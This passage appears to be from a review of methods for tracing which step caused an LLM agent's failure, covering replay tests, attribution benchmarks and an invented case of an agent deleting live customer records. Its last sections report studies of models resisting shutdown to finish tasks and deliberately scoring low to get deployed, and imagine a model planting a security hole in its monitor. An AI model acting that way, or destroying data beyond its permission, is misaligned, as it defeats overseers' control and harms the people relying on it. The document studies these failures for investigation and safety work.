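Barrak attributes a wrong final answer to the critic if the executor had the right answer, to the executor if only the planner was right, and to the planner if all three were wrong. The last rule may be unfair to the planner on hard questions, because the executor might have got them wrong anyway. A repair test doesn't help much here, because the planner's output is an answer, and repairing it would mean giving the executor the solution.

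### Replaying a single incident

An investigator can test whether a step mattered in a single incident by restoring the system to the moment before that step, changing the step, and letting the agent continue. Rerunning the whole task is harder to interpret because, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out, later steps may differ for reasons unrelated to the change. The paper tests changes to an agent's context by replaying just one decision.

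*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to test how well models diagnose failures. Its agents handle refunds, orders and stock in a simulated online shop. A second model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The agent continues the run five times after the replacement and, as a control, five times after its original action at the same step. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate in the control.

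The control matters because agents often recover without a repair. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and repeated the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the control, repairs based on a useless diagnosis would have seemed to fix more than a quarter of the failures.

In one failed run, an agent was supposed to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but the required email was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five in the control. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none in the control. Another model raised a refund at step 42 from €2.66 to €12.26, and the agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times in the control.

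If the change had no effect, a difference of three in five against none in five would still arise by chance about one time in six, so neither the lookup nor the bad refund is conclusive alone. The run also had at least two places where a correction might have worked. The score counts tasks completed exactly as required, down to the cent, and does not measure the money that some failures would cost a real customer.

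A failed correction also doesn't rule out a step as the cause, because the interruption itself can disturb the agent. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) calculates the best possible result of intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail. For the model Qwen-3-8B, this would raise accuracy on a set of questions from 57.0% to 64.7%, while choosing the better of two complete runs would raise it to 68.0%.

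### Ten re-runs from each step

*Causal Agent Replay* does not need anyone to write a correction. It keeps everything before a chosen step, lets the same model decide that step again, and counts how often the run ends badly. Suppose the bulk-deletion run had four steps, and an investigator re-ran it ten times from each one in a copy of the company's systems. These are invented results:

| Re-run from | First thing the agent does again | Harmful runs (of 10) | 95% interval for the true rate |
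|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Interprets the request | 1 | 2–40% |
| Step 2 | Writes the plan | 2 | 6–51% |
| Step 3 | Writes the deletion command | 9 | 60–98% |
| Step 4 | Decides whether to run the command | 9 | 60–98% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, which are suitable for small samples:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

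Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of harmful runs, $n$ is 10, and $z$ is 1.96.

The important comparison is between steps 2 and 3. In the re-runs from step 2, the agent kept the original interpretation but wrote a new plan, and only two runs were harmful. In the re-runs from step 3, it kept the original plan too, and nine were harmful. So the original plan raised the risk by about 70 percentage points compared with the plans this agent usually writes, though with so few runs the true difference could be from about 27 to 87 points.

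Re-running from step 1 also gives the agent a new plan, which would prevent the harm in most runs even if the original interpretation had been fine, so the low count from step 1 is not evidence against the interpretation. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore attributes the harm to the latest step where deciding again still reduces it, with a confidence interval for the reduction that excludes zero. With these counts, that is step 2.

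Under this rule, collecting more data can move the blame from the plan to the command even when the rates stay the same. If the investigator made 100 re-runs from each step and found the same proportions, ten of those from step 4 would be harmless. That is enough to show that deciding again at step 4 makes some difference, so the blame would move to step 4, the command. An investigator should decide beforehand how large a reduction has to be to count.

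The counts should follow a different pattern if the failure happened another way. If the agent had misread "old" by chance, the counts might be 1, 9, 9 and 9, because every re-run after step 1 would keep the misreading. If it had planned well but put the wrong identifier in the command, they might be 1, 1, 1 and 9.

The hardest pattern to interpret is 9, 9, 9 and 9. The model may misread "old" nearly every time or write the same bad plan every time, so having it redo either step doesn't help. Re-running can reveal mistakes that the agent usually avoids, but for mistakes it makes habitually, the investigator has to replace the interpretation or the plan with a correct version. Even the clear pattern of 1, 2, 9 and 9 shows only that the plan mattered, and someone still has to read the plan to find the missing check.

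### Fixing the random draws

Each new sample from a language model involves new random draws. An investigator can let these vary, as in the ten re-runs, or try to reuse the original ones. Letting them vary gives an estimate of how often a changed plan would lead to harm. Reusing the original draws is a way to check whether the records would have survived that morning if only the plan had been different. The second method is closer to the but-for test, so it may matter more to a lawyer than to an engineer.

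Using the same random draws with and without a change also makes the comparison more precise, because luck affects both versions equally. Statisticians call these common random numbers. They work well in a simulator but are difficult to use with a language model. Once a changed plan leads to different text, the thousandth random draw no longer belongs to the same decision in both runs. Models on shared servers can also give different answers even with randomness turned off, because the calculations vary slightly with the other requests being processed. *Causal Agent Replay* found that a local model with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random sequence, can repeat a run exactly.

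Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether replays match the original run. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each state and continued from it, using a fixed program in place of the agent throughout. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states were identical byte for byte, but they did not include the run's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that position too, every run matched.

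The five restored copies of each state agreed in all 24 cases because they all started from the same wrong position. An investigator who only compared copies would have trusted them. Checking outcomes wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the final scores were the same in every run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who blames part of an agent's history to run an experiment and report how well the replay matched the original.

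That standard seems reasonable, but the kind of match should depend on the question. For ten fresh re-runs, the restored system needs to produce harm at the same rate as the original, though its wording can differ.

### Who decides what a correct output is

In a repair test, someone has to write the correct interpretation, plan or command, and their choice can change the result. A correct plan for the clean-up could confirm which database is open, or specify the test database. It could also show the developer a list of the affected customers and wait for her approval. Any of the three would have stopped the bulk deletion. But the approval step would also have saved the records when the agent misread "old", because the developer would have noticed real customers on the list. An investigator who used that plan as the repair would find that planning could have prevented both losses, and might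 overlook the misunderstanding.

Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem because their task, adding up numbers, has only one right result. They acknowledge that realistic tasks often have several correct plans, so an agent can depart from the plan it received without making a mistake. Nushi and colleagues used majority votes for the captions. Kästner and colleagues note that judges may disagree about whether a caption is good, and nobody can settle the disagreement by checking a specification.

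The person who writes the repair may also know more than the system did. After the accident, everyone knows that the session was open on the live database, so it is easy to write a plan that accounts for this. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing models with a program that receives the same observations and never sees the hidden state of the simulated business. The researchers found that frontier models mostly failed at acting on the situation rather than at estimating it. The program still had an advantage because it knew the true probabilities behind the simulation, while the models had only a description in words.

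Automatic tests can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examined a benchmark that determines the correct result by running a reference solution in the same environment as the agent. The benchmark never undoes the reference solution's changes, so a program that scores the agent after the agent's session has ended reads the reference solution's results instead of the agent's. A repair that fixed nothing could then appear to succeed.

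### What nobody can run again

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to replay all 71 failed runs in an old collection from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They ran the recorded code again without calling a model. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the original output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 did. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in text, such as the expiry time of a login token. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and test results, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 matched with the resets.

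But two reconstructions can match on all these checks and still behave differently. In one case, two versions of the same run matched, but when the same short program was added to the end of each, it could change a playlist in one version and was refused access in the other. The versions differed in which login tokens were still valid, and neither the output nor the database showed this.

The bulk deletion depended on a similar hidden detail, namely which database the session had open. If the restored copy starts a new session on the test database by default, all the re-runs will be harmless. The investigator might then wrongly conclude that the plan was safe.

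An investigator also can't repeat the deletion on real customers. *Causal Agent Replay* replaces tools that have real side effects with imitations, and a company would similarly have to use a copy of its databases. The copy won't include a colleague who might have noticed the deletion and stopped it, or customers who placed orders while it was running. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the accident, and re-runs with a new model are weak evidence of what the old one would have done.

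Editing the agent's log can't replace a saved copy of the system's state from before the error. If the investigator removes the deletion from the log while the records are still gone, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that measuring the full effect of an error requires returning to such a state. If the company didn't save one, the investigator has only the log to work from.

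## Finding the decisive step by reading the run log

Barke and colleagues report that their annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on a typical log of a failed run, or about 62 hours for the 170 logs in their collection. To save this time, researchers have tried since 2025 to get language models to find the decisive step, the step to which they attribute the outcome. They compare the models' answers with labels, mostly from human annotators, on runs that ended in a wrong answer or a failed test. None of these collections records whether a run would have harmed anyone.

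### Three definitions on one log

Researchers disagree about what makes a step decisive. Suppose the software company also has a script that clears old records from the test database, and a reviewer model has to check which database each deletion will affect. The agent understands the developer's request, and the log contains five steps:

| Step | Component | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Calls the script but misspells the name of an argument |
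| 2 | Script | Rejects the call and deletes nothing |
| 3 | Agent | Plans to delete all customer records older than ninety days in whichever database its session has open |
| 4 | Reviewer | Approves the command without checking the database |
| 5 | Database | Runs the approved command and deletes the live records |

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive step as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Here that is step 1, because with the right argument name the script would have cleared the test database and the agent would never have touched the live one.

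Barke and colleagues choose the earliest failure from which the agents did not recover. The agent recovered from the rejected call and could still have done the job safely, so they would choose the plan at step 3.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, choose the earliest point at which failure became inevitable:

$$t^{*}=\min\{\,t:\ \Omega(\mathcal{T}_{\le t}\oplus\mathcal{T}')=0\ \text{ for every feasible continuation } \mathcal{T}'\,\}.$$

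Here $\mathcal{T}_{\le t}$ is the log up to step $t$, and $\Omega$ is 1 if the whole run succeeds and 0 if it fails. A run still counts as recoverable while a later component is responsible for catching the error. If that component misses the error, the failure is attributed to it, so the decisive step is the reviewer's approval at step 4.

The decisive step in this log is therefore an execution error, a planning error or a failed review, depending on the definition. An engineer who looked only at step 1 would correct the argument name and leave a dangerous plan and a careless reviewer in place. The definition from Barke and colleagues seems the most useful for deciding which stage to repair. The inevitability definition suits questions about oversight, but it doesn't count a planning error as decisive whenever somebody else was supposed to check the plan.

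The formula is also hard to apply literally. A language model can write almost anything, so until the deletion runs, an agent nearly always notices the mistake in some possible continuation. Annotators have to decide which continuations are realistic and which agent was responsible for stepping in. Judgments about omissions raised the same difficulty.

The definitions also pick out different steps in real logs. In one Magentic-One run, the original label marks an error, but the orchestrator recovered from it by switching from the web agent to the file agent. Barke and colleagues instead blame a later step that relied on an invented file path.

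### The Who&When benchmark

Most of this research depends on Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs that Ge and colleagues also used to test FAMAS. Zhang and colleagues collected the runs from 127 agent teams that were trying to answer questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. The 58 Magentic-One logs are much longer than the 126 logs from automatically assembled teams.

The expert annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled the doubtful ones by discussion. The definition of a decisive step depends on what would have happened after a correction, but the annotators judged this without re-running the systems. A model's answer that differs from a label may therefore occasionally be right.

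Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a model to find the step:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then halves that part again until one step remains.

Binary search needs only six decisions for a log of 64 steps, but a wrong first decision rules out the right step for good. Step accuracy, the share of logs in which a method identifies the right step, fell from about 15% for logs of ten steps to nearly zero for logs of about a hundred.

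The way a benchmark counts steps also affects the score. Who&When splits the Magentic-One orchestrator's choice of the next agent into several entries. The longer logs therefore average about 52 entries but only 29 calls to a language model. A model that identifies the right decision but selects a neighboring entry gets no credit.

### Newer models on the same logs

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several 2026 models on part of Who&When. They do not state the size of their test split, but they almost certainly used 28 of the 58 longer logs and 63 of the 126 shorter ones, because every score is a multiple of 1/28 on the longer logs and 1/63 on the shorter ones.

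The table compares these results with older ones for all 184 logs. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compiled the older results in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Agent accuracy is the share of logs in which a method names the right agent.

| Method or model | Agent, longer logs (%) | Step, longer logs (%) | Agent, shorter logs (%) | Step, shorter logs (%) |
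|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o, all at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o, binary search | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1 | 25.0 | 61.9 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.9 | 28.6 | 57.1 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
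| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

GPT-4o did worse than random choice at finding the decisive step in the shorter logs. The newer models clearly beat random choice on both shorter and longer logs, so the common claim that language models can barely do this task is out of date.

The ranking among the newer models means little. On the longer logs, Opus 4.8 found the right step in 11 of 28 cases (95% interval: 24% to 58%) and Opus 5 in 10. Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 (64% to 92%).

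An agent accuracy of 82% is not enough to attribute a harmful outcome to a stage, because one agent can carry out all three stages. The coding agent that deleted the customer records interpreted the request, wrote the plan and issued the command itself. Blaming the coding agent would therefore be correct in all three histories of the deletion, whether it misunderstood the request, planned badly or made a mistake in execution. Distinguishing between these requires finding the right step, and on the longer logs even the best model usually picked the wrong one.

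### Signals inside small models

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether small models contain information about the decisive step that doesn't appear in their answers. They ran seven open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the logs and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They then trained a linear probe on roughly half of the logs. This simple classifier uses the activations at the end of each step to estimate whether that step is the decisive one. The probe's prediction for each test log was the step with the highest score.

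On the shorter logs, the probes found the decisive step in 37% to 48% of cases, compared with 11% to 24% for the best prompt for each model. On the longer logs, the probes found it in 18% to 29% of cases and the best prompts in 4% to 18%. The probe for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.6% on the shorter logs, close to Opus 5's 50.8%.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer but fail to state it. This may overstate what the models encode, because the probes were trained on labeled logs from the same benchmark and the prompted models were not. A probe could pick up patterns in the benchmark, such as decisive steps tending to come early or from a particular agent. A classifier given only each step's position and its agent's name would be a useful comparison. If it did nearly as well as the probes, their results would be weak evidence that the models encode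 what went wrong.

The researchers then tried to use this signal to improve the models' answers. They used the labeled logs to find attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, that concentrated on the decisive step. For each new log, they selected a step by a vote among these heads, then adjusted other heads to make the model more likely to name that step. Step accuracy was higher than with the best prompt for all seven models, reaching 22% to 38% on the shorter logs. However, agent accuracy sometimes fell. For the Qwen model on the longer logs, it was 32.1%, compared with 64.3% with the best prompt. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, which rules out most commercial models.

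### Logs that include what each component received

Who&When mostly records what agents wrote and leaves out the exact prompts and context they received. This can make it impossible to tell which stage caused the failure. Suppose the log shows the coding agent's command but not the database tool's earlier message, "connected to live". An investigator can't tell whether the agent overlooked the message or never received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of the Who&When runs from the recorded outputs alone.

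TraceElephant is a collection of 220 failed runs with complete inputs and outputs, the settings and code of each system, and an environment for rerunning it. Automatically assembled teams produced 85 of the runs, Magentic-One produced 91, and SWE-Agent, a single coding agent, produced 44. For SWE-Agent, the labels name a function such as planning or tool use, which is much closer to naming a stage.

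In the main tests, GPT-4o had the correct answer to each task and could look up individual steps as it needed them:

| Information available | Agent or component accuracy (%) | Step accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| Without settings and code | 57 | 23 |
| Without inputs | 56 | 19 |
| Without either | 54 | 17 |
| Full log and replay | 66.7 | 33.3 |

The labels were the same throughout, so the drop from 30.3% to 17% must come from the missing information. Inputs mattered more than settings and code. Storing everything an agent received is probably worthwhile for a company that wants to be able to investigate its agents, even though such logs are larger and contain more private data.

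Without the correct answer, GPT-4o found the decisive step in 26.1% of the full logs. An investigator of a harmful deletion will usually have the advantage of knowing the correct outcome, since the company knows that the live records should still be there.

For the replay test, the model proposed up to three suspect steps and what each should have produced. The system then reran from a suspect step, with a request changed to avoid the mistake, and the model checked the next three steps for improvement. This raised step accuracy by three percentage points, or about seven runs. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because many runs would still have failed for other reasons. So a successful check shows that the agent's behavior improved over those steps, but not that the correction would have made the run succeed.

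Early errors were the hardest to find in the Magentic-One logs. Step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad assumption or a poor division of the work often has no visible effect until later steps fail. Misread requests and bad plans usually occur early, so an automatic reader may find a wrong identifier in the final command more easily than a misunderstanding that led to a correctly executed deletion. The logs from the other two systems showed no such trend, so it may depend on how Magentic-One works.

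On SWE-Agent, GPT-4o named the right component in 63.6% of runs and the right step in 29.6%. This is some of the best evidence on how well a model can distinguish planning from tool use inside one agent, but it comes from only 44 runs.

### Checking each step against constraints

AgentRx, the tool that Barke and colleagues built, first looks for broken rules and only then asks a model for a diagnosis. It works as follows:

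1. Convert the log to a standard format.
2. Have a language model write constraints that apply to the whole run, based on the descriptions of the tools and any company policy.
3. At each step, add constraints that follow from the request and from what has happened so far.
4. Check every constraint that applies to the step, with code where possible and otherwise with a language model.
5. Record each violation with its evidence.
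6. Give the log, the violations and a checklist of failure categories to another model, the judge, which chooses the decisive step and a category.

In the retail run where the agent miscounted the shop's T-shirts, AgentRx generated a constraint that recounted the available shirts in the tool's reply and compared the result with the agent's number. The violation showed where the agent had misread the reply. The judge can ignore a violation if the rest of the log suggests that it didn't matter.

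Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improves step accuracy by 75% on average over prior work. The prior work here is a Who&When prompt, which they adapted to ask for the first unrecoverable failure. The gain over their own judge, which used the same model (GPT-5) but no constraints, is smaller:

| Runs | Median steps | Judge alone (%) | Best AgentRx version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (retail service) | 36 | 29.9 | 42.7 |
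| Flash (cloud incidents) | 3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| Earlier collections | 10 | 51.9 | 61.5 |

The high accuracy on Flash is less impressive because half of those logs have three steps or fewer. The last column also shows, for each group of runs, whichever of several versions scored best on those same runs. On Flash, the best version used the checklist but not the violations. The constraints seem to help most on τ-bench, where a written policy sets out what the agent may and may not do.

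When the judge chose the wrong step in a Magentic-One run, its choice was often far from the annotated step. Constraints and the checklist together reduced the average distance between the two from 22.5 steps to 12.4. That may still be too far for a reader to know which part of the run to examine.

A true violation can also lead the judge to the wrong cause. In one Flash run, a query failed because of a server problem, but most of the recorded violations concerned how the agent had made the query. In the Magentic-One run where the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had been downloaded, the judge blamed a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51. The same could happen with the deletion, because a constraint that every deletion must name the test database would flag the command whether the agent had planned badly or written the wrong identifier.

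The cheaper version of AgentRx, which writes all the constraints at once, cost about 18 cents per log, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone. Both cost much less than twenty minutes of an engineer's time, but someone still has to check the result.

### Tracing the failure backwards

Liao and colleagues start from the end of the log, using a method much like program slicing. Their system, EMFA, finds the step where the failure became visible and works out which earlier steps supplied its information. It then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. From these results it selects at most four candidate steps, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

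With GPT-4o, EMFA found the decisive step in 32.8% of the longer Who&When logs and 50.0% of the shorter ones, compared with 5.2% and 15.9% when GPT-4o read each log all at once. This is about as good as Opus 5 with an ordinary prompt, although Opus 5 saw only about half of the logs. It isn't clear how much combining better models with better search methods such as EMFA would help. EMFA did worse with three newer open models than with GPT-4o, finding the decisive step in 25% to 29% of the longer logs.

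EMFA also relies on fixed rules about which agent to blame, such as when to blame the one that wrote a plan rather than the one that carried it out. If these rules match the annotators' habits, they will raise the score without improving the search for causes.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition of the decisive step to failures with several causes. If no single correction would have saved the run, the decisive step is the one whose correction would have improved the outcome most. To measure this, a model estimates how the outcome would change if the steps were corrected one after another from the beginning, and each step gets credit for the improvement its correction adds. With GPT-5, DCFA found 24.1% of the decisive steps in the longer logs and 47.6% in the shorter ones.

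This scoring assigns more blame to later steps when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the harm. If the planner and the executor each named the live database independently, correcting the planner alone doesn't save the records. They survive only once the model has also corrected the executor, so the whole improvement, and therefore all the blame, is assigned to the executor. Chockler and Halpern would give each error a responsibility of 1/2. DCFA also measures improvement by how closely the imagined final answer resembles the correct one. For a deletion, that could be badly misleading, because "the old records are gone" is the correct report for both a safe run and a harmful one.

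Other methods reorganize the log or train a dedicated model. *CoLFA* (2026) groups steps by how agents hand work to one another, so that a model can compare related steps that lie far apart. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that found 63.3% of the decisive steps and 81.0% of the responsible agents in a collection called TracerTraj. A prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 32.7% and 54.3%. A program generated the TracerTraj labels, partly by deliberately inserting errors into runs. The location of an inserted error is certain, but such errors may be easier to recognise than an agent's own, especially for a model trained on many similar examples. These scores shouldn't be compared with those on Who&When.

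### When experts disagree

All of these scores assume that each log has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes models look worse than they are. Three hired specialists in AI systems examined 289 failed runs and marked every step that contributed to the failure, giving a reason and a better action for each. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Pairs of specialists disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

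Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of how the agents should have worked. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code. Similarly, one expert might fault the coding agent for abandoning the clean-up script, while another might see nothing wrong until it planned the unchecked deletion.

The benchmark, MP-Bench, therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them and compares this ranking with a model's. Its measure gives more weight to the top of the list:

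$$\mathrm{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_i g_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i g^{*}_i/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

In the simplest version, $g_i$ is the share of experts who marked the step that the model ranked $i$-th, and $g^{*}_i$ is the share who marked the $i$-th step in the ideal order. Suppose all three experts marked step 3 of the deletion log, two marked step 4 and one marked step 1. A model that ranked step 4 first, step 3 second and step 1 third would score 0.92. If step 3 were the only accepted answer, the model's first choice would score zero.

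In and colleagues ran each model three times and combined its answers. They used a version of the measure that gives extra weight to steps with wide agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer logs, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking, and 0.79 on the shorter logs, compared with 0.31. They conclude that earlier findings of near-random performance came from flawed benchmarks rather than weak models.

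The objection is partly right, but the 60% figure doesn't show that experts would choose different decisive steps that often. Two people can agree on the most important error even if one also marks several smaller ones. Also, In and colleagues deliberately gave the specialists no guidance about which perspective to take, whereas annotators for the other benchmarks received a definition to apply.

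Annotators who share a definition agree more. On TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured agreement before discussion with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. By Krippendorff's own guidelines, values below about 0.67 are too low even for tentative conclusions, so the step labels were shaky before the annotators discussed them. It's also unclear how many logs this figure covers, because the paper describes dividing the logs among the three annotators in that first round.

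Barke and colleagues report a higher mean kappa, 0.89, but it measures how consistently people applied the failure categories to 30 runs. People may also find it easier to agree on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.833 for a model that could run code and tests while determining whether the agent or the task was at fault. Weaker models attributed failures to the task too often and produced plausible excuses for the agent.

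Ambiguous labels can't explain all of the models' errors. On TraceElephant, GPT-4o found far more decisive steps when it also had the inputs, although the labels stayed the same. On Who&When, newer models did several times better than GPT-4o on the longer logs. Disagreement among experts still limits the scores we should expect, but nobody knows by how much. A reasonable compromise is to accept more than one answer where experts have good reasons for each, as *RecordRoute* (2026) allows in its definition of a correct attribution.

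An investigator can also ask for several suspect steps instead of one. The rankings were better when In and colleagues combined single answers from different companies' models than when they asked one model three times. On the longer logs, the best combination scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the best single model. For the five-step deletion log, such a list might contain the misspelled argument, the unchecked plan and the careless approval. The company could then correct each in turn in a copy of its systems to see which corrections save the records.

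## Telling a misunderstanding from a knowing violation

An investigator who has found the step that caused the harm may still not know why the agent took it. Suppose the software company also kept a project file with the rule "never touch the live database", and the coding agent read it at the start of its run but still deleted the live records. The agent may have taken the rule as advice for human developers, or assumed that the developer's request overrode it. Or it may have understood the rule as the company meant it and knowingly broken it to finish the task.

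An agent commits a knowing violation when it understands an instruction correctly and acts against it. This meets the definition of a planning error, but violations are worth treating separately, as James Reason does, because they need a different remedy from honest mistakes. Clearer wording can fix a misreading, but an agent that knowingly breaks a rule may break the clearer version too, so the company may have to retrain it or remove its access to the live database.

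In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson and Aditya imagine a laboratory that catches a model adding a security hole to the code that monitors it. They expect people to under-react as long as the model could have been confused. Formal definitions of intention are little help without a utility function, so researchers instead change the situation and watch what the model does.

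### Making the instruction clear

The main test is a repair test on the agent's interpretation. The investigator restores the situation as it was before the harmful act, rewrites the instruction so that it has only one reasonable reading, changes nothing else, and runs the agent many times. If the harmful behavior stops, the ambiguity probably contributed to it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* pairs this with a change in incentives. An agent misbehaving more often when its goals conflict with its operators' goals points towards misalignment. In the deletion case, the company could add "this rule overrides any request" to the project file and run the agent in a copy of the company's systems. It could then keep the clear rule and give the agent a strong reason to break it, such as a target for freeing up storage.

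### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. In their version, the model requests one problem at a time and must submit all its answers at the end. After the third request, a message announces that the next request will shut the machine down, so a model that allows the shutdown can't submit its answers.

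They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version:

| Version | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7 |
| Prompt warns that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84 |
| Prompt gives the shutdown instruction precedence over all others | 100 |
| Same precedence, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100 |
| Original wording, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100 |

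The 7% covers only the runs in which the model immediately requested the next problem. Anything else counted as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit the answers early, so the model did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version with the clearest wording. When a behavior never occurs in $n$ runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is 0.3% for 1,000 runs and 0.6% for 500.

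Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. Their best evidence is the version in which the model expects to be wiped, because a survival drive should be most likely to appear there. But their clearest prompt also told the model to keep requesting problems, because the model had sometimes stopped in the belief that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that added instruction.

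Palisade also tried clearer prompts, and some resistance remained. When Google DeepMind ran those prompts in its own setup, they worked less well than DeepMind's wording. A Palisade researcher replied that the group had never claimed to find a survival drive, and that he and Nanda agree that the models resisted largely to finish the task. But Palisade found that some models still resisted when told that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions. The researcher added that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes a particular behavior, whereas Palisade had found the resistance on about its second try.

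Not all of this seems to be misunderstanding. In the 84% version, the prompt said that the model must comply. When Gemini didn't, it reasoned that it had to finish the task or save its progress, so it had apparently registered the instruction and ranked it below another one. A commenter on the post argued that the model sees shutdown as an obstacle to its goal and obeys the clearest prompt only because explicit instructions currently carry more weight. One of the researchers replied that a model can reason this way about one assigned task without any general tendency to preserve itself, and the compliance figures are consistent with both explanations.

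A behavior that stops when the instructions are worded clearly may still reveal a disposition. If an agent puts its task above a safety instruction unless it is told which takes priority, it will do so again when a developer forgets to specify.

### Models that underperform on purpose

*Why Did My Model Do That?* (Aditya and Gerson, 2026) investigates several kinds of suspicious behavior, including deliberately low scores on an easy arithmetic test. The model reads in its prompt that if it scores above 50%, its developers won't deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. It also reads that the developers want to determine whether they can deploy it. DeepSeek R1 often inferred from these two statements that the user wanted a low score.

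| Version | R1 runs scoring 50% or less (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 60.5 |
| Added sentence saying that the aim is to measure the model's maximum ability | 34.9 |
| Deployment sentence removed, documentation lengthened, consequences marked as a note for developers | 6.5 |
| Deployment sentence removed, documentation lengthened, consequences moved to a list of past changes but still in force | 4.2 |
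| Incentive reversed, so that a low score has the bad consequences | 1 |

If they had stopped after adding one sentence, they might have concluded that R1 was knowingly defying the user. A behavior that persists after a clarification can therefore still come from confusion, because the model may not treat the new wording as settling what the user wants. In 89% of the shutdown-study runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

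However, R1's reasoning could also have come from a model that understood the request and put deployment first. In one run, R1 noted that the user wanted an accurate measurement, then decided to answer half the questions wrongly in order to be deployed. Both successful rewordings also made the consequences less prominent, so they may have weakened a motive as well as removing an ambiguity.

The same changes reduced o3's rate from 31.6% to 0%, but Aditya and Gerson are less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full reasoning. A researcher who worked on an earlier study of o3 objected that confusion can't explain all of its behavior. In that study, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the consequences were unrelated. This held for many prompts that didn't contain the ambiguous sentence. One of the two investigators has since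 conceded that confusion is far from established for o3.

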